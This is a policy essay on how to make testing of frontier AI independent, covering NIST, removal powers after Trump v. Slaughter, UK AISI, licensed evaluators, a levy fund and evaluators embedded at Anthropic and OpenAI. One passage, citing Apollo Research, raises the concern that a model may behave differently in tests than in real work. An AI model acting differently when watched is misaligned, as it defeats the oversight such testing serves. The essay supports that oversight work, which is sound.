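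Neither bill had become law by October 2026, according to a survey of such bills in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER AI Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but experience with the Computer Security Act of 1987 suggests it might not do much more. NIST soon signed away much of the authority it gained from that act, partly because it had too few experts to manage without the NSA. The centre would need money as well as a mandate. A separate budget line would stop NIST's managers from spending the centre's funds on something else, but Congress would still set the amount each year.

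### Dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to be able to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. A 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, allowed it to bar the President from removing a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for a reason such as neglect of duty. Dozens of other boards and commissions had similar rules, so a reformer might have proposed the same for an AI testing board.

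On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, on the view that such limits were unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the President and be removable at will. The Court held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies.

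The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently because of its "distinct historical tradition", and an AI testing board has no comparable history. In a separate case that day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, as reported in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

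A board that only measured models and published the results might argue that it does not exercise executive power. According to the Court, an agency exercises that power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, which such a board arguably would not do. But the Court's earlier exception for expert boards without much executive power came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the majority said it was overruling anything left of that case. The argument is therefore weak until a court accepts it, and weaker still for a body that licenses evaluators or can block a model.

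The ruling changes little for NIST's director, since Weeks could already demand Astin's resignation in 1953. It may matter more to the staff. The Court did not decide whether the President can directly remove officials whom a department head appoints, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court's reasoning may also affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants.

Congress can still control how an agency works. The Court has never questioned general rules of procedure, so Congress could require a minimum number of board members to be present, or a vote from a minority-party member, before a board acts. These rules make it harder for one party to control a board but can also leave the board unable to act.

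A duty to publish would probably be more useful for a testing body. Congress could require a summary of every completed test within, say, 60 days of a model's release, and require the Secretary of Commerce to tell two committees in writing whenever a summary is withheld. The 1987 act contained a similar rule for presidents who overruled a security standard. A president could still dismiss the centre's head, but the successor would have the same duty. The duty would not guarantee honest summaries, and officials might avoid it by reducing the number of tests.

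Secure jobs do not guarantee sound decisions either. The FTC commissioners who dismissed the complaint against AD-X2 in 1956 had the job protection that the Court has now removed.

### Keeping frontier tests out of NIST

Some people think strengthening the centre inside NIST would be a mistake. CNAS's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (2024), the think tank's summary of an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that NIST succeeds because it keeps politics away from science and concentrates on measurement. It also argues that people will begin to doubt NIST's neutrality if the agency has to judge AI systems itself. The article already called the AI Safety Institute "increasingly politicized".

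Later events partly support this. The centre lost two heads in four months of 2026, and the White House became involved in its publications. The 1995 fight over the Commerce Department also shows how a controversial programme, in that case grants to industry, can endanger laboratories in the same agency. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products after the battery affair.

But NIST's face recognition tests are a strong counterexample, and Brookings cites them as the model for a frontier testing body. The industry accepts these tests even when the results embarrass it, probably in part because they have no pass mark. Political pressure on frontier tests seems to come less from the measuring than from what officials may do with the results, such as taking a product off the market. NIST could reduce that pressure by measuring models and leaving all licensing and release decisions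 to others. The draft Great American AI Act would do the opposite by making NIST's centre a licensing authority.

The article's supporters also need another institution to run the tests. If NIST stopped, the NSA would most likely take over the cyber tests, and it would be no more neutral than NIST and much less open. A new civilian agency could avoid this, but it would start without NIST's reputation or laboratories and would still answer to the President.

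### The British institute

UK AISI is the obvious example of a government testing body outside a measurement agency. British ministers set it up in 2023 within what is now the science and technology department.

| | The American centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times as much |
| Legal basis | Created by the Commerce Department, without a statute | Created by ministers, without an act of Parliament |
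| Publication | Assessments of Chinese models, but no report devoted to an American one since 2024 | Detailed results, including on American models |
| Security services | Officials consult NIST on a test that the NSA helps to run | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ |

The British government renamed the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) the AI Security Institute in early 2025. According to Brookings, the new name emphasised AI risks related to "national security and crime". The institute has continued to publish since then, despite its closeness to the security services.

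The comparison suggests that money and ministers' support have mattered more than legal form. UK AISI may also have an easier job, because most of the companies it tests are American and the British government has less reason to protect them. But its position is not secure, because a minister might be able to stop it from publishing without Parliament's permission, and American developers could refuse it early access to their models.

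### Federal research centres as a second opinion

Another proposal would keep the classified test and add a check on it. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu suggests that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities or nonprofit companies run these laboratories under long-term government contracts. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

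These centres have secure buildings and experienced technical staff, so they could start sooner than a new organisation. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. The NSA and other agencies would still make the final decision, much as federal agencies decide whether to approve a cloud computing service after an assessor has examined it. In the cloud scheme, the company being assessed hires the assessor, so Liu's version would be more independent of industry.

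It would be less independent of government, because the centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, and the NSA is part of the Department of Defense. In 1953 the president of the National Academy of Sciences could refuse to review the battery work unless Astin stayed, because the Academy did not answer to Weeks. A laboratory that depends on defence contracts would find it harder to make such a demand.

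The Senate's inquiry into DES is the closest precedent for a classified check. It seems to have reached the right answer about tampering, but it did little to reassure critics who could not see its evidence. Liu's assessors might likewise usefully catch an error in the NSA's test without persuading anyone who cannot read their report.

Liu also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. This reform would be easier because it would not require giving outsiders access to the test.

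### A foundation for private money

Several federal agencies have an affiliated charity that can raise private money and spend it faster than the government can. Congress has created seven such foundations for research agencies since the 1980s, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants one for NIST. They have raised an average of $67 for every dollar of federal support. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised nearly $600 million and hired more than 3,000 temporary health workers.

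AI companies offer salaries many times higher than federal ones. For AI testing, the main attraction of a foundation is that it could pay its fellows closer to what industry offers and lend them to NIST under an existing law on temporary transfers. It could also pay for urgent tests of a new model without waiting for the next budget. By mid-2024 the EPIC Act, a bill to create the foundation, had passed the House science committee with the support of four former NIST directors.

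The Bureau's shortage of cryptographers in 1973 supports the idea of hiring fellows, because a few well-paid outsiders might have given it someone to consult besides the NSA. But fellows leave, and NIST needs people who will still be there when a problem returns five years later. Some fellows would presumably also hope for a job at a company they had tested.

The donors are a bigger problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* supports the plan but gives two worrying examples. Coca-Cola donated to the CDC's foundation for research on obesity and diet. The National Football League was funding a study of brain disease through the foundation for the National Institutes of Health, and allegedly tried to influence who would carry it out.

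The federation proposes to ban anonymous donations, make donors declare their interests and keep them out of decisions about projects. These rules would prevent the crudest interference, but donors could still choose which foundation to support and when to stop. The federation names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the large donors to AI work. Philanthropists like Schmidt may give for good reasons, but a company that did badly in a test they had funded could easily question the result. Private money would therefore be safer for buildings, training and open competitions than for testing a particular company's model.

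IFP says the foundation should not replace money from Congress, but a successful foundation might make it easier for Congress to cut NIST's budget.

### Licensed private evaluators

Most recent legislation relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private expert bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe the main laws and proposals:

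| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Who gets checked | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Companies that volunteer | A state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | Companies that volunteer, under a pilot with up to five IVOs | The state's consumer protection department |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Not specified |
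| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | NIST's testing centre |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Before the House | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | The Commerce Department |

A writer in Fortune (2026) argued that the FRONTIER AI Act would create a market for checking AI and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. This is plausible because most people with the necessary skills now work for AI companies, and steady demand would give some of them a reason to leave. Private evaluators would also be harder for a President to silence than a government office.

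A market can reward lenient evaluators, however. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency refused a top rating, the bank could try another, and many risky mortgage investments ended up with excellent ratings. An AI company that can choose its IVO can shop around in the same way. In Connecticut, a company that passes can also use the result to support its defence in a civil lawsuit, which makes a lenient evaluator more valuable.

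A similar problem arose in the battery dispute with Keith Laidler, Jess Ritchie's paid consultant. Laidler was an expert, but to judge what he wrote, readers needed to know who was paying him. Illinois at least requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but its law doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify.

Under the federal proposals, the Commerce Department or a centre inside it would approve evaluators. A Secretary who disliked an evaluator's findings could threaten its licence, which might be as effective as dismissing a director. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government could approve evaluators instead. The United States already relies on a nonprofit, ABET, to accredit engineering degrees. An outside body would reduce political pressure on evaluators but give more influence to whoever controlled it.

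The Great American AI Act draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make it harder to hold a careless evaluator responsible, but an honest one may need the protection. Ritchie sued the government for $2.4 million, and a small laboratory could not afford to defend such a case against a company as rich as OpenAI. The draft would override some state AI laws, so it could replace stricter state rules.

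The timing of audits is also a difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading companies release a new model about every two months. At that rate, a company would release about six models between the yearly audits in Illinois and about three between the six-monthly audits in the federal proposals. An audit of the company's general procedures may stay valid through several releases, but a test of one model probably will not.

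Kalkar and her colleagues also think the laws focus too much on catastrophes and the companies that build the largest models. They want IVOs to check ordinary uses as well, such as screening job applicants or tutoring children, because a model that is safe for drafting emails can be harmful in a hiring system. They are right that testing the model alone would miss this. But there are few qualified evaluators, so a law that covered every risky use immediately would probably produce many superficial checks.

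### Who pays, and how a levy would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Companies would pay into the fund, and an independent administrator would choose and pay the IVOs. Evaluators would bid for each job with a written plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. A company could object to an evaluator who had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose the replacement.

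Suppose the fund needs $50 million a year. Testing takes $30 million, and the other $20 million goes on repeat tests, training, public reports and administration. The administrator gives each company points according to how much testing its models need, and divides the cost in proportion:

| Company | Points | Yearly fee | Fee if company A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | $30 million | None |
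| B | 15 | $15 million | $24 million |
| C | 5 | $5 million | $8 million |

If company A got a bad result, it would still owe $30 million and could not hire a friendlier evaluator. Evaluators would be paid for finishing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. Part of the $20 million would be reserved for repeating disputed tests, and neither the company nor the first evaluator could block its use.

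The last column shows the plan's main weakness. If company A stopped building frontier models, the cost of testing would fall to $12 million, but the other $20 million would not change, and the two remaining companies would pay 60% more. An administrator who knew this might hesitate to offend company A. The National Bureau of Standards was in a similar position in 1953, when it lost its weapons laboratories and, with them, most of its income. A larger reserve or more payers would reduce the effect of losing one company. Kalkar and her colleagues want businesses that use AI to contribute as the system grows.

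The model for the levy is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The law requires these companies to pay the board's fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. The board has far more companies to charge than an AI fund would. It is also exposed to politics, since in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of its members' protection from dismissal. Drug companies similarly pay fees towards the government's review of their products, and the government decides whether to approve those products.

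Voluntary funding is easier to arrange than a levy, but also easier to stop. Meta set up a trust with $130 million to fund the board that reviews its content decisions. Meta cannot easily take that money back, but the board needs the company to add more to keep going. A levy avoids this dependence because it is compulsory, but Congress or a state must first pass a law to create it. Kalkar and her colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they may benefit from such a fund, but this does not weaken their argument about who should choose the tester.

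### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

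Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model shortly before release is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model can do harm in that time. Apollo, itself an evaluator, argues that a test just before release could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators inside the company can also see whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and could compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real work.

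By mid-October, Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, equipment and desks at its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its results and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

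Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, from two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. They had also discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and stopping anyone based at one company from working at a rival at the same time.

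Companies reasonably worry about revealing how they train their models, because the details can be worth a great deal to competitors. But the same details may be the best evidence of whether a model is dangerous. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this, because METR's terms allowed it to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR could also state its main conclusions freely. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check most of the reasoning.

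OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo accepted. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

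That last rule should discourage OpenAI from refusing too often, but the company could still keep an employee's warning out of the report. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The arrangement also covers very different kinds of work. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares this to contract work.

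Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. A rule against owning shares does not address this closeness, which is hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, but a second evaluator from a different background would help.

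Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. A bank supervisor, by contrast, works for a regulator with legal powers. The experts who reviewed the Dual_EC affair in 2014 similarly lacked the power to demand the original documents.

A law could give evaluators some of the power they lack. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator who could order a company to hand over evidence. They would also let evaluators report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company would then gain less by withholding documents, because it would not get a favourable report. Until such a law exists, evaluators can protect themselves best by publishing the rules of an evaluation and agreeing them in writing with the company before they start, which Astin failed to do with Ritchie in 1952.
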